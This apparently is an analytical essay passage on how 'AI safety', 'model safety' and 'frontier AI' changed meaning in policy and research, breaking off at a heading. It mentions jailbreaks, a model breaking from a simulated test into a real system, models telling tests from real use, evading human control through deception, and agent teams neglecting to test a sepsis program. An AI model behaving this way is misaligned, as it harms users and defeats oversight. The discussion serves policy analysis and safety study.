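*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has changed but does not recommend a definition. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which researchers in the 1970s used for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later came to cover milder cases, such as a single act or aggression between equals, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to cover new kinds of cases, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

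Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the definition of safety used in safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for industrial electronics and cars. Safety there commonly means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. What counts as acceptable differs between industries and involves a value judgement. Among harms to health, engineers have traditionally worried about death, burns, broken bones and severe psychological injury.

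Measured against this, "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as discrimination in lending or the erosion of democratic institutions. It has also crept vertically, from trauma down to low mood and emotional dependence. Some researchers now propose adding a mental health benchmark to safety tests of language models. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the widening to the technology. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules within a single domain, which limited the damage they could do. A chatbot can hold personal conversations with people everywhere, including people who are lonely or depressed.

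On this account, which follows the word "safety" out of engineering, existential risk is a late addition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini follow the phrase "AI safety" from its first users and say the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase. Both histories can be right because they start from different places. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that their comparison covers a change of context as well as a change over time. Someone who objects that "safety" originally meant something else has to say which history they have in mind and explain why the older meaning would serve better now.

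Broadening the meaning of "AI safety" has had benefits. Risk assessments that consider more kinds of harm give a better picture of how those harms interact. Developers also have to explain in a safety case which risks they have reduced, and for whom, because "safe" could refer to burns, bias or extinction. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

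Broadening the term has also caused problems. After the British summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for people who had lost theirs. Fearnley and Habli see two worries in these criticisms, that the field will take on more than it can manage and that its central term will stop meaning anything definite. Adding existential risk caused a separate dispute, because some people who work on safe AI do not want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, two movements that have promoted concern about humanity's long-term future.

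A vague concept also makes it easier to pass off general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and Harding and Kirk-Giannini use nearly the same word for the abuse of a narrow concept. Since a company can evidently exploit a vague concept or a narrow one, the better protection is to ask which harm it claims to have reduced and how it measured the reduction.

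Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress or regress. They think a concept covering everything would be useless in practice, while the traditional one might miss many real harms. Their refusal is reasonable, because how broad the definition should be depends on its purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research. Safety science defines a condition that a system can meet, and people dispute whether a model can meet it apart from the setting in which people use it. A government could, without contradiction, fund research on every kind of harm from AI and call a system unsafe only when it poses an unacceptable risk of a stated harm. But an institute with limited staff has to choose what to study.

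### Britain's change from safety to security

The British institute began with a broad remit. Its mission in 2023 was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI, and the UK government listed four areas for its first evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
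- the safety and security of systems, meaning how well their safeguards resist attack
- loss of control

The same paper put both safety and security in scope. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* even used analysing training data for bias as its example of a tool the institute might provide.

On 14 February 2025, after a change of government, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The document also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, that would work on subjects including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It emphasised the institute's work with the Ministry of Defence's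 science laboratory.

Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute's tests support Hogarth's claim. When it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, they concentrated on biology, cyberattacks and software development. But the 2023 plan had made bias and discrimination part of an evaluation priority, and the new announcement removed them. Freedom of speech had not been among the four areas.

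Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his own department would handle the work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination, and through the department's work on AI assurance. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed, although the 2023 plan had already included open-source systems. He ended by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

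That warning kept loss of control within the remit and gave "security" an unusual meaning. Security specialists normally protect a system from an adversary, but here the system itself might be the adversary. By Fearnley and Habli's standard, "security" had crept horizontally to include part of what "safety" used to cover.

Observers disagreed about the direction of the change. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the original mandate. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and warned that such systems themselves endanger national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) described the new mandate as broader because it covered both safety and security. That reading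 is hard to defend because the 2023 plan already covered both. The change is better described as a focus on a narrower range of harms and closer ties to the police and the military.

### America's change and the summits

The American institute lost "safety" from its name four months later. In its 2024 vision statement, the institute had promised to advance the understanding and mitigation of risks from advanced AI. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

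Some of CAISI's tasks resembled those of the British institute. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for capabilities that threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Other tasks were about international competition. CAISI would assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for backdoors in them, and track the spread of foreign systems. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

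The following table compares the subjects that the official documents name for each institute.

| Subject | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Included | Included | Included |
| Child sexual abuse images | Not named | Included | Not named |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not named |
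| Psychological and privacy harms | Included | Not named | Not named |
| Foreign regulation of domestic companies | Not named | Not named | Included |

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names but gave them different mandates. The word "demonstrable" may matter more to CAISI's work than its new name. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack by having it carry out part of one. It is much harder to demonstrate that people would lose control of a system that nobody has built yet. The phrase "such as" allows CAISI to study loss of control, but the statement does not require it to.

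MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the change for an advocacy group and included a comment welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description fits the testing well enough, but not the task of opposing foreign regulation. This task gives CAISI an awkward double role, because a body that defends American companies abroad has a reason not to publish bad news about their models. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had promised both that AI systems would meet national security standards and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

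The international summits had dropped "safety" from their titles earlier. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where "frontier AI" was the other prominent term. The next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, and Britain co-hosted it while its own institute still had "safety" in its name. The AI Action Summit in Paris ended a few days before Kyle spoke in Munich, and New Delhi held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Renaming a summit takes away no staff or legal powers, since a summit has none. But the order of events suggests that "safety" was losing favor with governments before either institute dropped it.

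### Did the work follow the name?

By late 2026, the British institute's leaders were warning the prime minister about loss of control. If the word "security" had determined what the institute studied, one would expect it to work mainly on attackers and to neglect accidents and loss of control. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), reported that AI systems capable of improving themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

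Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The old word, "safety", also remained in use. Byrne's introduction to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) pointed to a recent report by MPs on "AI safety".

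Other policies that autumn used the language of both safety and security. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that ministers would consider adding protections against loss of control to a cyber security bill. They would also look at how to report near misses, incidents that almost caused harm. Airlines have long used such reports to prevent accidents, so a standard method of safety engineering may enter British law through a security bill. The accompanying speech, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), used both terms in its title.

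The institute's published research shows a similar mixture. The work featured on the AI Security Institute's website in late 2026 included a comparison of how well open and closed models perform cyberattacks. Two recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This is security research in the ordinary sense, and it fits Kyle's instruction to test both kinds of model. The website also featured a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. The 2023 plan had listed persuasion both as a capability that malicious people might use and as an effect on society, so it could remain in the institute's work if either heading were dropped.

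Bias had no such second heading, and none of the featured projects concerned it. This is consistent with the 2025 announcement, though a home page is a small sample of an institute's work. The explicit sentence about bias probably mattered more than the new name. The word "security" doesn't exclude research on discrimination any more clearly than research on runaway AI, yet the institute dropped the first and kept the second, as the minister had said it would. Because the name and the instruction arrived on the same day, nobody can separate their effects completely. Rapid progress in AI is another likely reason for the growing attention to loss of control, and it would have affected the institute under any name.

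In America, too, the published work followed the written tasks. In September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared their performance, cost and security with those of American models and measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The June statement had listed this kind of assessment among CAISI's tasks, but no one would have predicted it from the words "standards and innovation" alone. Cooperation with Britain also continued under the new names. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office reported that the British institute was evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government.

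Britain's AI Security Institute describes its current mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That mission is not limited to security risks, and it could include bias again if ministers changed their instructions. Kyle's letter left research on bias to his department. In July 2026, the government announced that it would abolish that department and distribute its functions, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. Responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office. The programmes on bias also had to move elsewhere, and the institute's mandate no longer gave it a reason to take them on.

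## "Model safety": whether safety can belong to a model

The British and American institutes and developers test models before release, and developers publish their results in reports called system cards. Engineers normally apply "safe" to a system in a particular use, but readers often conclude from good test results that the model itself is safe. Since 2024, researchers have argued about whether a model can be safe on its own. The answer affects who is expected to prevent harm: the developer that trains the model, the company that builds a product on it, or the organizations that protect the public from attacks of any origin, such as email providers and health agencies.

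### What a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model. In their first example, phishing, a language model writes a persuasive email that warns an employee of an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model has no access to it, so the only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails.

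Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology and politics. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask a model, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, concerns bioengineering in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite a finding that, on social media, true but misleading information did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information. None of these requests requires a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

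They list several practices that assume safety is a property of the model. Companies pay for red teaming before release, in which testers try to make the model produce dangerous output. Some campaigners want limits on open models, which anyone can download and run. Lawmakers look for an amount of training compute above which a model is risky enough to regulate.

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red teaming but change its purpose. Since people can misuse any model, they want red teams to find out what new things attackers can do and warn defenders early. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has a reason not to look too hard. If a developer discovered that its model could run an attack made up of innocent-looking steps, it could not fix the model and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. They think most defences belong where attackers use the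 output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

One of their exceptions is AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because the public loses much less from that than from a ban on emails. A model that lacks context can therefore still be the right place for a safeguard if the misuse is serious and the public loses little from a blanket refusal.

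### Cullen O'Keefe's reply

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) answered in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it. He thought that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

As practical advice, this is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded, but it does less to support O'Keefe's title. A developer can reduce risk by changing a model without making the model safe for every use, just as better brakes make driving safer without making a car safe at every speed on every road.

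The two sides still differ over where most of the effort should go, and the answer probably varies with the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applied less strongly to bias, toxic output and accidents. They also agreed that it makes sense to study models to understand wrong answers to election questions. A voter who asks when the polls close isn't hiding a harmful purpose, and the error comes from the model.

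### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by three safety engineers at the University of York, compares two approaches to safety. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" because it assesses a product where people will use it. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, trace the faults that could cause it, and add protections so that no single fault leads to harm. The right protections depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. If the same robot works in a factory, maintenance staff are most at risk, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

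Developers of general-purpose models practise "upstream" safety. They measure what a model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack, and then add controls, mostly without knowing how people will use it. A car-industry standard allows something similar for a "safety element out of context", a part that engineers analyse before they know which vehicle will contain it. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to every wheel or only at the rear, and analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

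Upstream work can still supply facts that downstream engineers need. Developers know, for example, that models often do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. A carmaker can turn this into a specific question, such as whether the differences between French and German road signs could cause a self-driving car to take a dangerous path. McDermid and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a systematic method for this step. They also note that jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time in some tests, whereas engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations. Whether the jailbreak rate is unacceptable depends on what the model is doing.

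They would divide regulation similarly. A maritime agency would assess a model that plans ships' voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. A national AI regulator would handle direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections, and failures that could affect many industries at once. It would also share what it knows about the models with the specialist agencies.

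### One model, two products

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it.

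Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Anthropic restricts only one of them for safety reasons, so safety cannot be a property of the underlying model alone. "The model is safe" could describe the model together with its safeguards and permitted users, or it could mean only that the model seldom does harm without being directed to. The word "model" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic uses it both for what the two products share and for each product.

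Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". Anthropic's method was to send requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had believed that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

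Safeguards of this kind are outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, but the developer still operates them. They also block harmless requests, a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted for refusals by the model itself. Anthropic acknowledged this at launch but said the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A developer can also tighten its safeguards. After a jailbreak led the United States to impose export controls, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier (a program that sorts requests) that blocked the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New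 Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

The application process for Mythos is another way to deal with missing context. A filter cannot determine from a question about a virus alone whether it comes from a vaccine laboratory. A company that has vetted the laboratory can, so the people who control access to the model have context that the model still lacks.

The classifiers and vetting work only while Anthropic controls access to the model. Anyone who stole its parameters could run it without them, as could anyone who downloaded an open model of equal ability. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open and closed releases might differ little in safety if most defences lie outside the model, though they granted that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users. The Fable safeguards make that suggestion less convincing. They also strengthen O'Keefe's argument as it applies to open models,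 since changes to the model itself are the only protection that comes with a downloaded model, and further training may remove even those.

### When copies of a model work as a team

The setting can also matter when nobody intends misuse. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with tools such as a file editor, and companies increasingly run several agents together. The Gradient Institute (2025) warned that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same job to one agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model.

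The first job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the cost limit allowed treatment for at most 14.

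The second job was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. These targets conflicted too, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues tried five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. They scored safety as the percentage of sepsis cases caught or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent.

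| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. So a developer cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different job.

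Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis job, but adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The explanation is weaker for the news job, where the same adjustment removed 16% of the gap, which was not a statistically significant reduction. The researchers controlled how the agents were organised but not whether they tested or fixed anything, so the cause of the gap is less certain than its existence.

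Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. Teams organized this way caught about as many sepsis cases as single agents did, and came close to them on the news job with every model except Opus 4.6. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout. McDermid and colleagues warn that when one AI system checks another, the two may fail in the same way if they learned from the same data. Every reviewer in the experiment was a copy of the model that had written the code, so the experiment did not test whether a different model would review better.

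The study cannot show how common such gaps are. Srinivasan and colleagues chose jobs on which earlier research had found a gap, used only Anthropic's models, and took the single agent's choice between safety and cost as the standard. When teams wrote consulting proposals, the gap in ethical quality was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most of the other models.

A supporter of O'Keefe could reply that developers should train models to take more responsibility in teams. That might help, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that goes beyond its assigned task can also be dangerous. A coder who rewrites a colleague's file may save patients in one team and break a working system in another, so whether conduct is good depends partly on the role people gave the agent.

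### Three claims that share a word

People who call a model safe or unsafe may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence and different action.

| Claim | What would support it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The model has dangerous capabilities | Tests of what skilled people can do with it when safeguards are off | The developer, by restricting access and preventing theft; public defenders, by preparing |
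| The model tends to behave badly | Tests and records of what it does when given the chance | The developer, by retraining or withholding it |
| A deployment of the model is acceptably safe | A safety case that covers the use, the users and the safeguards | The deployer, under the regulator for that field |

The first claim comes closest to describing a property of the model. A glass is fragile even when packed in foam, and a model can be able to help make a weapon even if its safeguards block every request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had played down this danger, arguing that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. The newer finding suggests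 their example was too reassuring, but a model still cannot tell what a biologist intends.

Capability tests also need a stated limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the 5.2 model fell short of the next biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have crossed it. Outside testers may look at only one capability. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could do AI research and development, and found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. This is not a verdict on the model's safety, because the assessment did not cover weapons or how the model treats a distressed user.

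Claims about behaviour are harder to separate from the setting. The same system card raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. An incident in a test can have causes inside and outside the model. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error connects it to the internet and it breaks into a real company's system. Retraining might make the model more careful, but someone would still have to fix the configuration error.

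Test results can also make a product look less safe than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that the company applies in production. The model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. That is a good reason to work on the model, but a customer cannot infer from it how often the finished product would comply.

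A product that is safe for the general public is not necessarily safe for a hospital. Fable's special safeguards are meant to stop hackers and weapon-makers. They would not reveal that a sepsis program built with Fable had missed half of the patients with sepsis. The hospital, or the company that sold it the program, has to test for that, but may not do so if it believes Fable's developer has already established that Fable is safe.

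Developers can argue for each safety claim separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A regulator or customer could ask for the same separation, and could then see which claim had failed if something went wrong.

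Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a model property because it would be convenient. A company could release any model that passed its tests and be liable only if its guarantees failed. Without that rule, they say, responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy". As a start, they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers should help pay for defences elsewhere, though no law requires it. In the phishing case, most of that cost falls on the email provider. Even if a model passed every test, the provider needs to know that attackers can now use it to write a convincing personal message to every employee of a company.

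## "Frontier AI": how the term entered policy in 2023

Testers cannot examine every new model for dangerous capabilities, so governments need a way to pick out the ones to examine first. Since 2023, many governments have called these models "frontier AI". The term entered policy within about four months. In July 2023, a group of researchers defined it as models that are very capable and possibly very dangerous, and four companies founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In November, Britain held an international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Most later users of the term kept only the part of the definition about capability.

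### From new research to a class of models

People have used "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering research since at least the 1950s. *Frontier AI* (2023), a history of the phrase on the blog Making Science Public, traces "frontier AI" to news reports from 2018, quite a few of them Chinese. That March, for example, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted China to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In these early uses, the phrase meant new work in AI generally. It did not refer to a class of models or imply a threat to the public.

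*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave "frontier AI" the meaning that governments took up. It defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe ...". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

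"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It uses "could" because developers should assess a model's risks before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. According to the paper, no general model of mid-2023 appeared to have such capabilities, but regulators should assume that the next generation might. The definition leaves out specialised models, even dangerous ones. Someone who builds a model to design toxic compounds can foresee the harm, so narrower rules would suit that case better. General models are harder to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and copies can spread quickly.

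Twenty days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described it as a trade organisation and possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The joint announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy such models. Read strictly, a model stops meeting this definition once it counts as an existing model, but the companies presumably meant the leading models of the day.

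The British government used both kinds of definition within a few months. In April 2023, according to the Making Science Public history, it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained that the term covered models that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper for the November summit, dropped that condition and applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the time, these were mainly language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

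Later users mostly followed the summit's definition. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* uses the British wording and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have adopted the term. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define the term by capability alone in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence mandated by the Bletchley summit.

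| Who used the term | Capability required | Must severe danger be possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Highly capable foundation model | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Beyond the most advanced existing models | No |
| UK taskforce, September 2023 | Highly capable foundation model | Yes |
| UK government, for the November 2023 summit | Equal to or beyond the most advanced models of the day | No |
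| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Particularly capable general-purpose AI | No |

### Why danger dropped out

A practical reason to leave danger out of the definition was that a regulator would otherwise have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. The Forum's founders may also have had a commercial reason, since using the researchers' definition would have meant describing their best products as possible threats to public safety.

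Under the researchers' definition, someone who doubts that a model could do severe harm must also doubt that it is a frontier model. The summit's definition lets that person accept the label and ask for evidence of danger, which is an advantage. But an official who learned the term in September could easily have assumed in November that there was already reason for alarm about every frontier model.

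*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* reintroduced danger as a separate consideration. It gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety, especially for systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, but the summit's scope was slightly wider, including specialised models with dangerous capabilities, such as some for bioengineering. It excluded "sub-frontier foundation models", so a general model just behind the leaders was out of scope whatever it could do.

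### Trying to write a legal definition

Anderljung and colleagues knew that their wording was too vague for a binding law, and in an appendix they looked for a more exact definition. They adopted the six requirements listed by Schuett, one of the co-authors, and added two more. The definition should cover only models that there is good reason to think are dangerous, and developers should be able to tell before training whether it will cover a planned model. These two requirements conflict because danger depends on what the finished model can do, but before training a developer knows only what will go into it, such as the data, the algorithms and the amount of compute.

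Anderljung and colleagues then tried to make each part of their definition precise. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list of "dangerous capabilities". However, developers could not tell from the list which training projects it covered, and the regulator might lengthen it until it overburdened developers. To limit additions, a legislature could name factors for the regulator to weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm that a model would add. Anderljung and colleagues expected those estimates to be very hard to make and to cause disputes. "Foundation model" was also vague, because nobody has settled how broad the training data or the range of uses must be.

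The word "could" was the hardest to define precisely, because no rigorous method existed for predicting which planned models would be dangerous. One option was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ operations. This rule is simple and objective, and a developer who can pay for that much compute can probably also pay to comply. But the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a formula to lower it, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. Another weakness is that someone could release a model just below the threshold and others could train it further.

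The other main option was to compare new models with the most capable ones that testers had shown to lack dangerous capabilities. The rules would cover only models likely to surpass these, and each model that testers cleared could raise the threshold. But a new model might use less compute than a cleared one and still be riskier because of a better algorithm or data. The regulator would have to know which differences mattered, and companies guard that information.

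They concluded that "none of the approaches we describe here seem fully satisfying", though they were optimistic that someone could find a good definition. Since any definition would probably cover too much, they wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. One example was to exempt all models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, when the compute to reach that threshold would have cost roughly $100 million or more. California's SB 1047 used similar figures a year later.

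### A category that moves

The British definition compares models with "today's most advanced models", where "today" could mean the day the definition was published or the day someone applies it. On the first reading, any model that matches the GPT-4 of 2023 will always be frontier AI. On the second, which is what people usually mean, models leave the category as better ones arrive. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post for people who advise governments, gives the example of GPT-4, which was then at the frontier but would presumably leave it once a much more powerful GPT-5 came out.

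A model does not become less dangerous when better models push it out of the frontier category. Suppose the best model in January can help a novice make a chemical weapon, and by December five developers have released better ones. The January model can still help the novice, and it is probably cheaper and easier to get. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models were only months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, so an ability that only frontier models have in spring may be available for anyone to download by winter, from a developer that was never at the frontier.

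A relative definition can also include a harmless model, because some model is always the best. The category that Anderljung and colleagues defined can be empty, and by their own assessment it may have had no members in July 2023. Its boundary also moves, but for reasons connected with risk. For example, a model might leave the category because society has become better at defending itself.

Developers would also find a relative definition hard to apply in advance. A company starting a year-long project cannot know what models its rivals will have by the end of it, and may still not know then if those rivals keep their best models secret.

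The proposal to compare new models with ones that testers have cleared avoids part of this problem, because only a test result, not a rival's new release, would free an older model from the rules. But clearing a model is difficult. The UK government noted in 2023 that researchers and users often discover capabilities that pre-release tests missed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

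A relative definition suits an institute that has to decide what to test next, because the newest models are the least understood. Anderljung and colleagues quote an earlier definition that made the comparison explicit by requiring a model to be close to the best existing ones and to differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A relative definition suits legal duties less well, because the reason for them lasts as long as the danger does, even after newer models appear.

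### The case for a narrow focus

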